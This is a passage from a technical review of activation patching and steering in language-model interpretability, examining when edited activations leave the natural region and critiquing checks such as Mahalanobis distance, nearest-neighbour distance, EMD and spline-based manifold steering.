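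Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in the residual stream itself, at most of the places they tested inside the network, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. This complicates the common advice to patch the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every update at a given position has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice in defence of its own patching. It also argues that its subspaces are nearly independent, so values from different prompts can be combined fairly freely, and independence does address the problem of unnatural combinations.

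An inflated effect does not prove that an activation is off-manifold. After the last state, only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits remain, so a patch there cannot activate a hidden unit in a later layer. The comparison with the whole state shows that the patch does more than the network does at that point, but not why.

### Changes that later computation ignores

An off-manifold change is harmless to a later step if it makes no difference to what that step computes. The clearest case is the null space of a matrix W, which consists of all vectors v with Wv = 0. For any such vector,

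W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so the result is the same however far v moves the activation. In each MLP of GPT-2 small, the output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are therefore in its null space, and a change confined to them can't affect the model's output.

A change to the residual stream is not guaranteed to be harmless, because many components read it. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 and found no subspace that all later components ignore. A change there can still be harmless in practice, but showing this requires measuring the network's behaviour.

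*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read a distance from the activations of a transformer trained on bracket sequences. Removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions the probe relied on left the model's predictions intact, while removing equally many random dimensions substantially reduced its accuracy. The model's predictions evidently did not depend on this information, at least on sequences like those in its training data.

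Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a matrix to any later computation ψ. Its behavioural null space, relative to a set X of activations, contains every v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X. In the test they derive from this, the researcher projects the patched activation onto a flat surface fitted to its nearest natural neighbours in the target class and takes v to be the difference between the two. If adding v to a range of natural activations barely changes ψ's output, the divergence counts as harmless.

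The test can go wrong in Grant and colleagues' four-input example. For the shifted B1, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to A1, A2, B1 or B2 never changes the predicted class, so if ψ is the class, the test classifies the divergence as harmless, although this is the patch that works through the hidden unit. For the shifted B2, v is (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Adding it to B2 changes the predicted class to A, so the test classifies the divergence as harmful, although the patched activation has the same effect on the three units as A1. If ψ is the numerical score instead, the test classifies both as harmful. These errors can occur because a displacement may have no effect when added to natural activations but still have one at the patched activation. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their test is approximate and may miss dormant changes in particular.

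Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a variable. Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, that rise and fall together, so natural activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5) but nothing like (5, 1). Copying b from (1, 1) into (5, 5) creates (5, 1). If later layers respond only to whether b is positive, the output stays the same, and the unnatural combination does not undermine the claim that only b's sign matters. But to judge the divergence harmless, the researcher has to know already that only the sign matters, which may be what the experiment was supposed to find out.

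### One patch, two claims

Whether a divergence does harm depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. For example, if c is at most 0.75, the patch that adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to B1 supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A. The hidden unit's involvement doesn't weaken that claim, which is about controlling the output. But the patch does not support the claim that natural class-A inputs get their label through the same mechanism as the patch, because unit 3 is zero on those inputs.

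Fact editing provides a real example. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact in a language model by making a small change to the output matrix of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such an edit has nearly the same effect as a suitable intervention along one direction. That intervention depends heavily on the ignored part of the direction. Without that part, its score fell below 0.001, where a completely successful edit would score 1.

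Editing a fact through a dormant pathway is legitimate if the goal is only to change the model's answer, since an edit is supposed to change the model. (Whether related facts change accordingly is a separate question.) But because an edit can work this way, its success is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

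Even a change in the null space can invalidate a sufficiently detailed claim. In the toy network with output 2h₂ + h₃, adding (0, 1, −2) to the hidden activation leaves the output unchanged, because h₂ contributes 2 more and h₃ contributes 2 less. The patch is therefore harmless if the claim is only about the network's output, but it can mislead if the claim is about how much each unit contributes. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect may have to push activations far along it, in which case the divergence is deliberate.

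## Checking an activation by norm, density and neighbours

Before interpreting an edit's effect, a researcher needs to know how far the edit moved the activation outside the natural region, whether or not the move was deliberate. The usual checks score the edited activation by comparing it with a reference sample of natural ones. Each check misses some unnatural activations, and the loop of weekdays is simple enough to illustrate most of these failures.

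Suppose that natural activations lie densely all the way round a circle of radius 1. The circle's centre is the mean activation, a vector of length 10 perpendicular to the circle's plane. The table gives the scores of five points in that plane on four checks, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Point | Distance from centre | Change in norm | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbour | Residual from local linear fit |
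|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the circle | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint of neighbouring days | 0.90 | −0.09% | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuesday–Friday midpoint | 0.22 | −0.47% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Empty centre | 0 | −0.50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three radii out | 3 | +3.9% | 4.24 | 2 | 0 |

### Norm

The norm check compares ‖h‖ with the range of natural norms for the same layer and token type. In the example, natural activations have a norm of √(10² + 1²) = 10.05. The Tuesday–Friday midpoint has a norm of √(10² + 0.22²) = 10.00, which is less than 0.5% lower, even though the midpoint has lost 78% of the weekday signal.

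In a model with normalisation layers, an activation's norm also affects the output less than its direction does. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions caused 219 times as much KL divergence in the output as swapping norms. Checking only the norm therefore misses most of what affects the output.

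An abnormal norm can still reveal a fault. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE on activations from Qwen3-8B. For the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, its reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the originals. The SAE's overall reconstruction score was as good as that of a redesigned SAE, so the score did not reveal the fault.

Rare tokens with huge norms can make the natural range too wide to be useful. Suppose every prompt has 100 tokens, the first has a norm of 300, and the rest average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Over all tokens, the mean is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 29. An ordinary token's activation could then grow to seven times its usual norm and still be within two standard deviations of the mean.

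Such tokens are common in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. Leaving out the first token cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Since dropping the first token is not always enough, it is safer to plot the norms and set a separate range for each group of tokens.

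### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation a is from the mean μ of the reference sample, allowing for the fact that natural activations vary more in some directions than in others:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ is the sample's covariance matrix. On the circle, the variance is ½ in each direction of the plane, so every natural point scores √2 and the empty centre scores 0. The centre is the worst possible interpolation but gets the lowest score, so a low score doesn't show that an activation is natural.

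The score also depends on the number of dimensions, d. The average of D² over the reference sample is exactly d for any distribution, because it equals the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. If the activations are Gaussian and d is 4,096, the scores cluster around √4096 = 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for examining reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One of its tools computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation and by default flags any distance above 2 as divergent. That threshold suits a single dimension, where about 95% of Gaussian values have a distance below 2. One of the two reward models in the paper has 4,096 dimensions, so the formula as printed would flag practically every natural activation too.

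Dividing D by √d would not make the threshold useful, because a cut-off of 2 would then correspond to D = 128, about 90 standard deviations above the Gaussian average, and would flag almost nothing. The paper's formula does not include this scaling, and the PyPI page for *reward-lens* 1.0.0 does not include details of how the tool scales the distance, so users should check the code before relying on the default. A better threshold would be, say, the 99th percentile of scores from held-out natural activations.

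The activations have to be held out because those used to fit Σ score artificially low. With 8,192 Gaussian reference activations in 4,096 dimensions, the reference activations score about 64, while fresh natural activations score about 90. With 4,096 or fewer, Σ has no inverse. Nadaf's other experiments used about 695 pairs of responses per model, which would be far too few to invert Σ if each response supplied one activation.

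A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the diagonal of Σ. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, from LM-Polygraph, a library that estimates how uncertain language models are, lists values of ε from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1. If the reference sample doesn't vary along some direction, a movement of 0.01 along it contributes 0.01/√ε to the distance, which is 0.03 for the largest of these values and over 300,000 for the smallest. The reference sample doesn't vary along dormant directions, so the choice of ε can determine whether the check detects a hidden pathway.

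Nadaf's library then classifies each patch it flags as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two responses, and as pernicious otherwise. No experiment in the paper tests this rule or the 10% threshold. Effect size is a poor guide because a patch that works through the model's usual mechanism should also have a large effect. If the library flags every patch, the classification depends only on effect size.

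The library compares a component's patched output with natural outputs of the same component. In the default mode, the patched output comes from a real run on the other response, so it is already natural for that component. A well-calibrated check would therefore pass most such patches, even if the output conflicted with the other activations in the patched run. Measuring the residual stream after the patch, at the same layer and at later ones, is more likely to reveal a conflict.

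### Neighbours and local fits

Nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest value of ‖v − xᵢ‖, where v is the edited activation and the xᵢ are the reference activations. It requires no assumption about the shape of the natural region, and when the circle is densely sampled, it gives sensible scores to all five points.

With real data, the result depends on which contexts are in the sample. The Tuesday–Friday midpoint is 0.81 radii from the closest day's centroid. That is 1.2 times the scatter Gupta and colleagues measured for a single weekday in web text, but 3.5 times the scatter that remained after they removed the shift due to context. The midpoint could therefore look unusual compared with prompts that share an opening phrase, but not compared with a general sample.

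In many dimensions, this check is biased towards averages. Two independent points from a standard Gaussian are about √(2d) apart, but each is only about √d from the mean. For d = 4,096, those distances are 91 and 64, so the mean is closer to its nearest neighbour than natural activations are to theirs. The midpoint of two reference activations is only about 45 from each of them. A researcher should therefore exclude the activations used in an edit from the reference sample, although the midpoint would still be about 78 from the others, which is less than the usual 91. Real activations vary strongly in far fewer directions than this Gaussian, so the effect should be weaker.

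Massive activations also distort raw distances. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Any score dominated by one direction can hide a large error, so the calculation is worth repeating without that direction.

Grant and colleagues also tried measures based on local fits. For one of these, they took the nearest neighbours of each reference activation xᵢ and kept enough principal directions to explain at least 95% of the neighbours' variance. They then measured how far v was from the closest of the resulting flat surfaces:

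D_local(v) = minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(v − xᵢ)‖

Here Pᵢ projects onto the directions kept at xᵢ. On the circle, the surfaces are tangent lines. None of them enters the circle, so the check detects interpolated points, which lie inside it. But tangent lines extend indefinitely, and two of them pass through any point outside the circle, so an activation steered far out in the circle's plane has a residual of zero.

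Another measure rebuilds v as a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1, and takes the remaining error as the score. Grant and colleagues call this a convex combination, but their formula allows negative weights. On the weekday loop,

1.33 × Monday − 1.66 × Tuesday + 1.33 × Wednesday

is the empty centre, so this error can be close to zero at the point farthest inside the loop. Reporting nearest-neighbour distance alongside either measure would catch both failures.

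### Density under a learned model

A density check estimates how probable an activation v is under a model of the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which centres a Gaussian on each reference activation and sums their values at v. This method depends on the same distances as the nearest-neighbour check and has the same problem in high dimensions.

A generative model can learn the distribution instead. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from web text, leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token. A model of this type learns a velocity field u(z, t) that can carry an activation z₀ to a point of pure noise z₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. In principle, following the field also gives the activation's density:

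log p(z₀) = log p_noise(z₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·u(z_t, t) dt

The term ∇·u is the rate at which the field spreads nearby points apart.

The reference sample here is the model's training data, so a prompt in an unusual format may produce a real activation with low density. Very high density is also suspicious, since the centre of a Gaussian has the highest density but produced a failed image. The natural range therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit.

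Luo and colleagues' models also treat each token position separately, so a whole activation copied from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt would have the same density in both. Detecting that the activation doesn't match its new prompt would require a model that covers several positions together or takes the rest of the prompt as an input.

### One activation or a population

The checks so far score one activation at a time. EMD and the Fréchet distance compare a whole set of edited activations with a set of natural ones, so they can't show which edits went wrong. If 1% of the edits land far outside the region of natural activations, the other 99% may keep the overall distance small.

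For two sets of N activations, EMD is the average distance under the best one-to-one matching π:

EMD = min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖

Matching edited activations one-to-one with natural ones can reveal a problem that nearest-neighbour distances don't show. If every edit produces the same natural activation, each edited activation is at distance zero from its nearest neighbour, but only one of them can be matched with that neighbour.

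Earth mover's distance (EMD) can be insensitive to a large shift along one direction when activations have many dimensions. For example, if activations vary independently along 4,096 directions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, shifting every edited activation by 10 along one direction raises the typical distance between an edited activation and a natural one by only 0.6%, from √8192 ≈ 90.5 to √8292 ≈ 91.1. Yet no natural activation lies nearly that far out in that direction. Computing EMD only along the patched directions would make the shift obvious.

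The Fréchet distance compares means and covariances:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The same shift of 10 adds 100 to the first term. But the Fréchet distance between two sets with equal means and covariances is zero, even if their shapes differ, so Gaussian noise with the circle's mean and covariance would pass this check.

Like EMD, the Fréchet distance needs a baseline measured between two sets of real activations. Luo and colleagues measured a baseline of 2.60 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 5.93 for samples from their diffusion model. The samples' distance is more than twice the baseline, although Luo and colleagues call them nearly indistinguishable from real activations and they look that way on a plot of the top two principal components.

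### Checks on the later computation

Distances alone can't distinguish a misleading patch from a harmless one. In the four-input network from Grant and colleagues, the shifted B1 and shifted B2 both have a norm of 1.32 and are 0.87 from the nearest natural activation, but only the shifted B1 works through the hidden unit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check how each one affects the next layer.

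A researcher can extend the earlier check on ReLU units, which flags B1 but not B2, by recording each unit's natural range in the relevant context and counting the units that the patch pushes outside it. This count needs a baseline too. At any given unit, a fresh natural activation exceeds the highest of 1,000 reference values about once in 1,001 cases, so about three of the 3,072 hidden units in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs would do so by chance. For the many models with smooth gates that are rarely exactly zero, the researcher also needs a threshold for counting a unit as "switched on".

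Checking units one at a time misses unusual combinations of values. In the earlier example where h₁ and h₂ cancel, copying only h₂ reverses the sign of the output, even though each coordinate still has a value that occurs on natural inputs.

A researcher can also repeat the patch in many contexts, which may expose a dormant change, but rare changes are easy to miss. If a change appears in a fraction p of contexts, the probability that it appears in none of n random contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a change that appears in 1% of contexts, a researcher needs 299 random contexts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A researcher who chooses contexts that resemble one another could miss the change no matter how many they test.

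The most direct way to check a claim about mechanism is to compare the patched run with a run on a natural input. If a patch is meant to make the network represent "Friday" and change nothing else, the researcher finds a real input with those properties and checks whether the two runs agree. Comparing only the output in a single context isn't enough, because the shifted B1 has the same score as A2 but differs in the units that produce it.

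Natural counterparts can be hard to find. Grant and colleagues found few in the dataset for Boundless DAS because the task involved continuous values, so they generated suitable token sequences. They also defined a counterpart as an average over several natural activations with the right variable values. Individual activations are safer for this check because an average can fall outside its own class, as the average of A1 and A2 does.

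### How well the checks predict trouble

Grant and colleagues' experiments on language models show how far edited activations diverge, and their examples of misleading patches come from networks they built by hand. They did not measure what fraction of large patching effects are spurious, although Nadaf cites them as saying that a "non-trivial fraction" are. They list the lack of a principled way to identify harmful divergence as a remaining gap.

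Grant and colleagues report one relevant correlation, from small classifiers trained on synthetic data. They trained 30 DAS alignments on some classes and tested them on others. Alignments with a higher EMD along the patched directions transferred less well, with accuracy about 0.3 percentage points lower for each additional 0.01 of EMD. EMD accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy.

This result only weakly supports using EMD to detect spurious effects. The alignments came from three training objectives, two of which penalised divergence, so the objective might explain both the lower EMD and the better transfer. The regression's errors were strongly skewed, which suggests that a few poor runs had a large influence. Most importantly, failing to transfer to new classes is different from working through a hidden pathway.

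A direct test would apply a check to many patches in a network of realistic size, some with mechanisms known to be natural and some with mechanisms known to be spurious, and count how many of each kind it flags. Until a check has passed such a test, a high score is a reason to investigate a patch, but the mechanism may be spurious even if the score is low.

### Reporting a patching experiment

A researcher can make a patching result much easier to judge by reporting the following:

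1. **The claim.** State whether the patch is supposed to show that an edit controls the output or that the network normally works this way. A claim about control needs much less evidence of naturalness.
2. **The reference sample.** Give the inputs, layer, token positions and contexts. Keep the source and target prompts out of it, treat tokens with massive activations separately, and hold out some natural activations for setting thresholds.
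3. **Scores for individual activations.** Report the norm, the nearest-neighbour distance and at least one measure that allows for the region's shape, at the patched layer and a few later ones. Express each as a percentile of the held-out natural scores.
4. **A positive control.** Run the same checks on a vector that ought to fail, such as the centre of a loop or an activation steered far too strongly. If it passes, the checks are not informative for this experiment.
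5. **A population distance.** Give EMD or the Fréchet distance together with the distance between two natural samples of the same size.
6. **The later computation.** Report how many units leave their natural range, how the effect varies across contexts, and whether natural counterparts produce the same intermediate activations. For a subspace patch, include the effect of patching the whole vector.
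7. **The effect among patches that pass.** Repeat the main analysis without the flagged patches. If the effect disappears, the original result depended on the activations that are hardest to interpret.

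## Interpolating along a curve fitted to natural activations

A researcher can design an edit to stay near natural activations instead of checking it afterwards. If the activations for weekdays lie on a loop, the obvious path from Tuesday to Friday follows the loop through Wednesday and Thursday. To follow that path, the researcher needs a description of the loop, either a formula chosen in advance or a flexible curve fitted to average activations.

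### Writing a known shape into the activations

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) used a circle as the curve. The researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and took the activation at the token "Monday". They learned a linear map from its top five principal components to a point on a circle with the seven days equally spaced. To make the model treat Monday as Thursday, they set the two circle coordinates to Thursday's values and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. The edit used the label "Thursday" but did not copy an activation from a Thursday prompt.

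In early layers, this moved the logits towards the new answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from another prompt, and usually more than copying its top five components. Perhaps no prompt would produce an activation whose components outside the circle were all at their average values, but that did little harm here.

Engels and colleagues also tested points off the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, they used 100 angles and every radius from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded which day had the highest logit. They conclude that the angle encodes the day. If so, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday should still pass through Wednesday and Thursday, but more briefly than the arc does. If the answer changes at the angle halfway between neighboring days, Wednesday and Thursday each take up 14% of the line, compared with 33% of the arc. Because they recorded only the winning day,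 the test would not show whether tokens other than weekdays gained probability inside the circle.

Some prompts seem to produce activations between the days. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very late on Monday" gave activations shifted towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" shifted them towards Sunday. This is some evidence that the curve between days represents something, at least in the two-dimensional plane that Engels and colleagues plotted. However, Gupta and colleagues found little in these gaps.

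Numbers need a more elaborate formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term gives a straight line, and the others repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, much as the last digit of a number repeats every 10. Linear regression gives the matrix C, which turns these nine terms into an activation.

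They then gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's value for the correct number. In GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer. The real activation raised it by 8.34, and its top nine principal components by 6.13. However, the helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65). A curve that contains enough information for one task can evidently lack information that another task needs.

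Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. The helix still outperformed the principal components, but a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect.

Simple averaging between neighbours does not easily explain the held-out result. If 47 is held out, the average of 46 and 48 keeps 81% of the amplitude of the wave that repeats every 10 numbers and 31% of the one that repeats every 5, and it has the wrong sign for the wave that separates odd numbers from even ones. The helix formula gets all three right if the model uses these waves. But every patch represented a whole number, so the experiment did not test what the model would do with the helix's point for 47.5.

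### A curve without a formula

Wurgaft and colleagues fit a curve without assuming a formula for it. Their main experiments used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and worked as follows:

1. Run Llama 3.1 8B on every prompt in the task, such as the 49 combinations of a starting day and a number of days from one to seven. Record the residual stream at layer 28, at the last token.
2. Keep the top 64 principal components, and compute the centroid for each answer.
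3. Draw a cubic spline s(u) through the centroids, where u is a position along the curve. For weekdays and months, u is the angle in the plane of the top two components. For letters and ages, it is the position in the known sequence.
4. To steer between answers at u₀ and u₁, take 50 points s((1−t)u₀ + tu₁), with t running from 0 to 1.
5. Insert each point into 16 randomly chosen prompts, replacing their 64 components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Record the output probabilities.

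Linear steering used the same centroids as endpoints but replaced the whole activation with a point on the straight line between them. So the methods differ in how much of the activation they replace as well as in the path they take.

This should not matter for weekdays, because 49 activations vary along at most 48 directions and 64 components capture all of that variation. The same is true for letters, which have 48 prompts. Months have 84 prompts and ages have 909, so linear steering may also overwrite differences between prompts that manifold steering preserves. This could account for some of linear steering's disadvantage on those two tasks.

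### Scoring the outputs

To judge whether a steered output looked natural, Wurgaft and colleagues reduced it to the probability of each possible answer plus a single "other" category for all remaining tokens. They compared two such distributions p and q with the Hellinger distance and the Bhattacharyya distance:

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √(Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

d_BC(p, q) = −ln Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ) = −ln(1 − d_H²)

The sum Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ) measures how much two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common, so the Bhattacharyya distance ranges from 0 to infinity.

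To build the behaviour manifold, they averaged the model's unedited outputs for each answer, took square roots, and drew a spline through the results. The energy of a steering path is the total Bhattacharyya distance from each of its outputs to the nearest point on this spline.

The paper's main text writes the energy as an integral over t from 0 to 1, which would make it an average, but its appendix describes a sum over the 50 points. The sum makes more sense. If the manifold-steering score for ages, 5.21, were an average, it would correspond to an overlap of only 0.5% with natural outputs, although the plotted outputs move smoothly from one age to the next. Dividing each score by 50 gives the typical overlap at a single point:

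| Task | Energy, manifold steering | Energy, linear steering | Typical overlap, manifold | Typical overlap, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99% | 98% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

Manifold steering reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average, and the difference was statistically significant on all four tasks. But for weekdays, most outputs on the straight line must also have been close to natural. An output split evenly between Tuesday and Friday has an overlap of about 0.71 with a confident answer of Tuesday, so it adds about 0.35 to the energy. Fewer than three such outputs out of 50 would account for the whole score of 0.93. The average also includes neighbouring days, which make up 14 of the 42 ordered pairs and for which the line and the curve nearly coincide.

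The energy also does not depend on the order of the outputs along the path. A path whose output switched directly from a natural Tuesday answer to a natural Friday answer would score close to zero, even though it skipped Wednesday and Thursday.

### Jumps between days

Plots of the outputs do show the order. Under manifold steering, probability moved from each answer to the next. Under linear steering, it jumped between non-adjacent answers, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more combined probability than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* has an interactive version of the weekday experiment, in which the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that aren't weekdays.

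A flat circle would not produce these jumps if only the angle mattered. But they could occur even if the later layers did nothing unusual and the logits changed in a straight line. Suppose that when the model answers Tuesday, the log-probabilities relative to Tuesday are −6 for Wednesday, −9 for Thursday, −10 for Friday and −4 for "other", and that these values are mirrored when it answers Friday. Halfway between the two, Tuesday and Friday are both at −5, Wednesday and Thursday are at −7.5, and "other" is still at −4. "Other" then has more than half the probability, and Wednesday and Thursday are never the most likely answer at any point along the line.

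If the log-probabilities instead followed the cosine of the angle between days, Wednesday and Thursday would be the most probable days at the midpoint. The jumps may therefore mean the activations at layer 28 separate the days more sharply than a flat circle does. The extra waves found in other models would have this effect.

### Comparing distances along the two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the behaviour manifold, without steering. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlation fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. They interpret these results as a shared geometry, in which distances on one curve are roughly proportional to distances on the other.

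For letters and ages, part of this agreement comes from supplying the order in advance. Even if the centroids of the 24 letters were all equally far from one another, with no meaningful arrangement, a path through them in alphabetical order would get longer by the same amount with each letter. If the average outputs were also equally far apart, distances along the two paths would match perfectly. The weekday result is more informative in this respect because the order came from the angles of the activations.

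### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which depends less on the fitted activation curve. They chose 20 evenly spaced points on the behaviour manifold between two answers, then searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They represented the activation path as 10 adjustable points joined by a spline, and allowed the search to change 32 of the 64 components. The search started from the straight line and minimised the squared Hellinger distance between the actual and intended outputs, averaged over 16 prompts.

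They compared the resulting path with the activation curve using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the curve) / (sum of squared distances to the path's own mean)

| Task | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search could have ended far from the curve. For weekdays, an output distribution fixes only seven independent numbers, while each activation had 32 adjustable components, so many activations could in principle give the same output. The search also started from the straight line, which gave the curve no advantage. Its result is therefore better evidence than the correlations that the shape of the curve matters for the output.

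However, the comparison included only the directions that account for 99% of the activation curve's variance. An optimised path could lie far from the curve in other directions without lowering its R², so a high R² does not establish that the path stayed in the natural region. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalised unusual norms to prevent what Wurgaft and colleagues call a "high-norm shortcut". If such shortcuts exist, an activation with a very unnatural norm can produce a natural-looking output.

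### Surfaces, uncertainty and a moving car

The same approach extends to concepts with two dimensions. In one task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5×5 grid and showed the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each adjacent to the previous one on the grid. The model had to learn the layout from the prompt, since these words have no such arrangement in ordinary text.

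They fitted a smooth surface through the centroids of the 25 squares, using each square's true row and column as its coordinates. Steering along one coordinate moved the predictions across the grid in order and had little effect on the other coordinate. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump. The approach also worked on a 9×9 cylinder, where one dimension wraps around.

To study uncertainty, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B which weekday falls a given number of days after another, up to 20, and grouped the prompts by that number. Larger numbers made the model less certain. Each group's centroids formed a circle, and together the circles formed a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering round the circles for the first three groups preserved both the order of the days and the group's level of uncertainty. This is relevant to whether activations inside the loop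 are natural, because the activations for uncertain answers seem to be shifted partly along the cylinder and may not just be those for confident answers moved towards the centre.

The visual test used Mountain Car, a simulated environment in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. A small recurrent network learned to predict the next video frame, using an encoder that turned each frame into 64 numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered these numbers between two car positions in 20 steps. Along the fitted curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end position.

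The numerical results for Mountain Car are less independent than they look. Wurgaft and colleagues did not get the probability of each position from the network's predicted frames. They calculated it from the distance between the encoder's activation v and points μ_b on the fitted activation curve:

p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

The formula defines "behaviour" by closeness to the activation curve, so the two must agree to some extent. The 0.996 correlation between distances on the two curves is therefore weak evidence about the network, and so is the reverse search that closely recovered the activation curve. The decoded frames are better evidence because the network's decoder produces them without this formula.

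### Steering a mean without changing the spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the intended output between two endpoints is precisely defined. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth but strongly curved path.

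Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, either in a straight line or along a spline through the centroids for the means in between. Both paths moved the mean, but on the straight line the output distribution also became much wider, and by a mean of 500 it no longer resembled one with a standard deviation of 100. On the spline, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. They show this in a plot and do not report error figures in the text.

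They describe this as steering that pushes predictions off the data manifold. But they edited activations after the last layer, where only normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, so no later layer could produce abnormal output from an unusual activation.

In fact, a straight line would work perfectly there if the model's outputs were exactly normal. The logit for a number x would then be −(x − mean)²/(2·100²) plus a constant, and averaging the squared terms for the two endpoints gives

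½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 40,000

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The midpoint would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Normalisation would, if anything, make this distribution narrower, because it scales up the shortened midpoint. The extra width would therefore have to come from endpoint distributions that aren't exactly normal. Most likely, the model gives very improbable numbers more probability than a normal distribution does.

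Wide outputs also occur without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's output quickly moved to the new mean but became wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the straight line clearly changes more than the mean. It is less certain that the line also leaves the region of natural activations. Comparing activations along the line with those that follow a switch could test this.

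One curve may not be enough to steer in every context. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline for changes in the mean and another for changes in the standard deviation, and tried to predict activations for other combinations of the two by adding the movements along each spline. The predictions did not match the real centroids, so a curve fitted at a standard deviation of 100 can't simply be shifted for use at a different standard deviation.

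### Between the centroids

Wurgaft and colleagues' activation curve passes exactly through the centroids, and their behaviour manifold passes exactly through the average outputs for the same answers. Inserting Wednesday's centroid should produce something close to the usual Wednesday output, though this isn't guaranteed, because an average activation need not produce the average output. The curved route from Tuesday to Friday passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line misses both. Part of manifold steering's advantage therefore comes from how the curve is constructed, and evidence for the curve itself has to come from the points between centroids.

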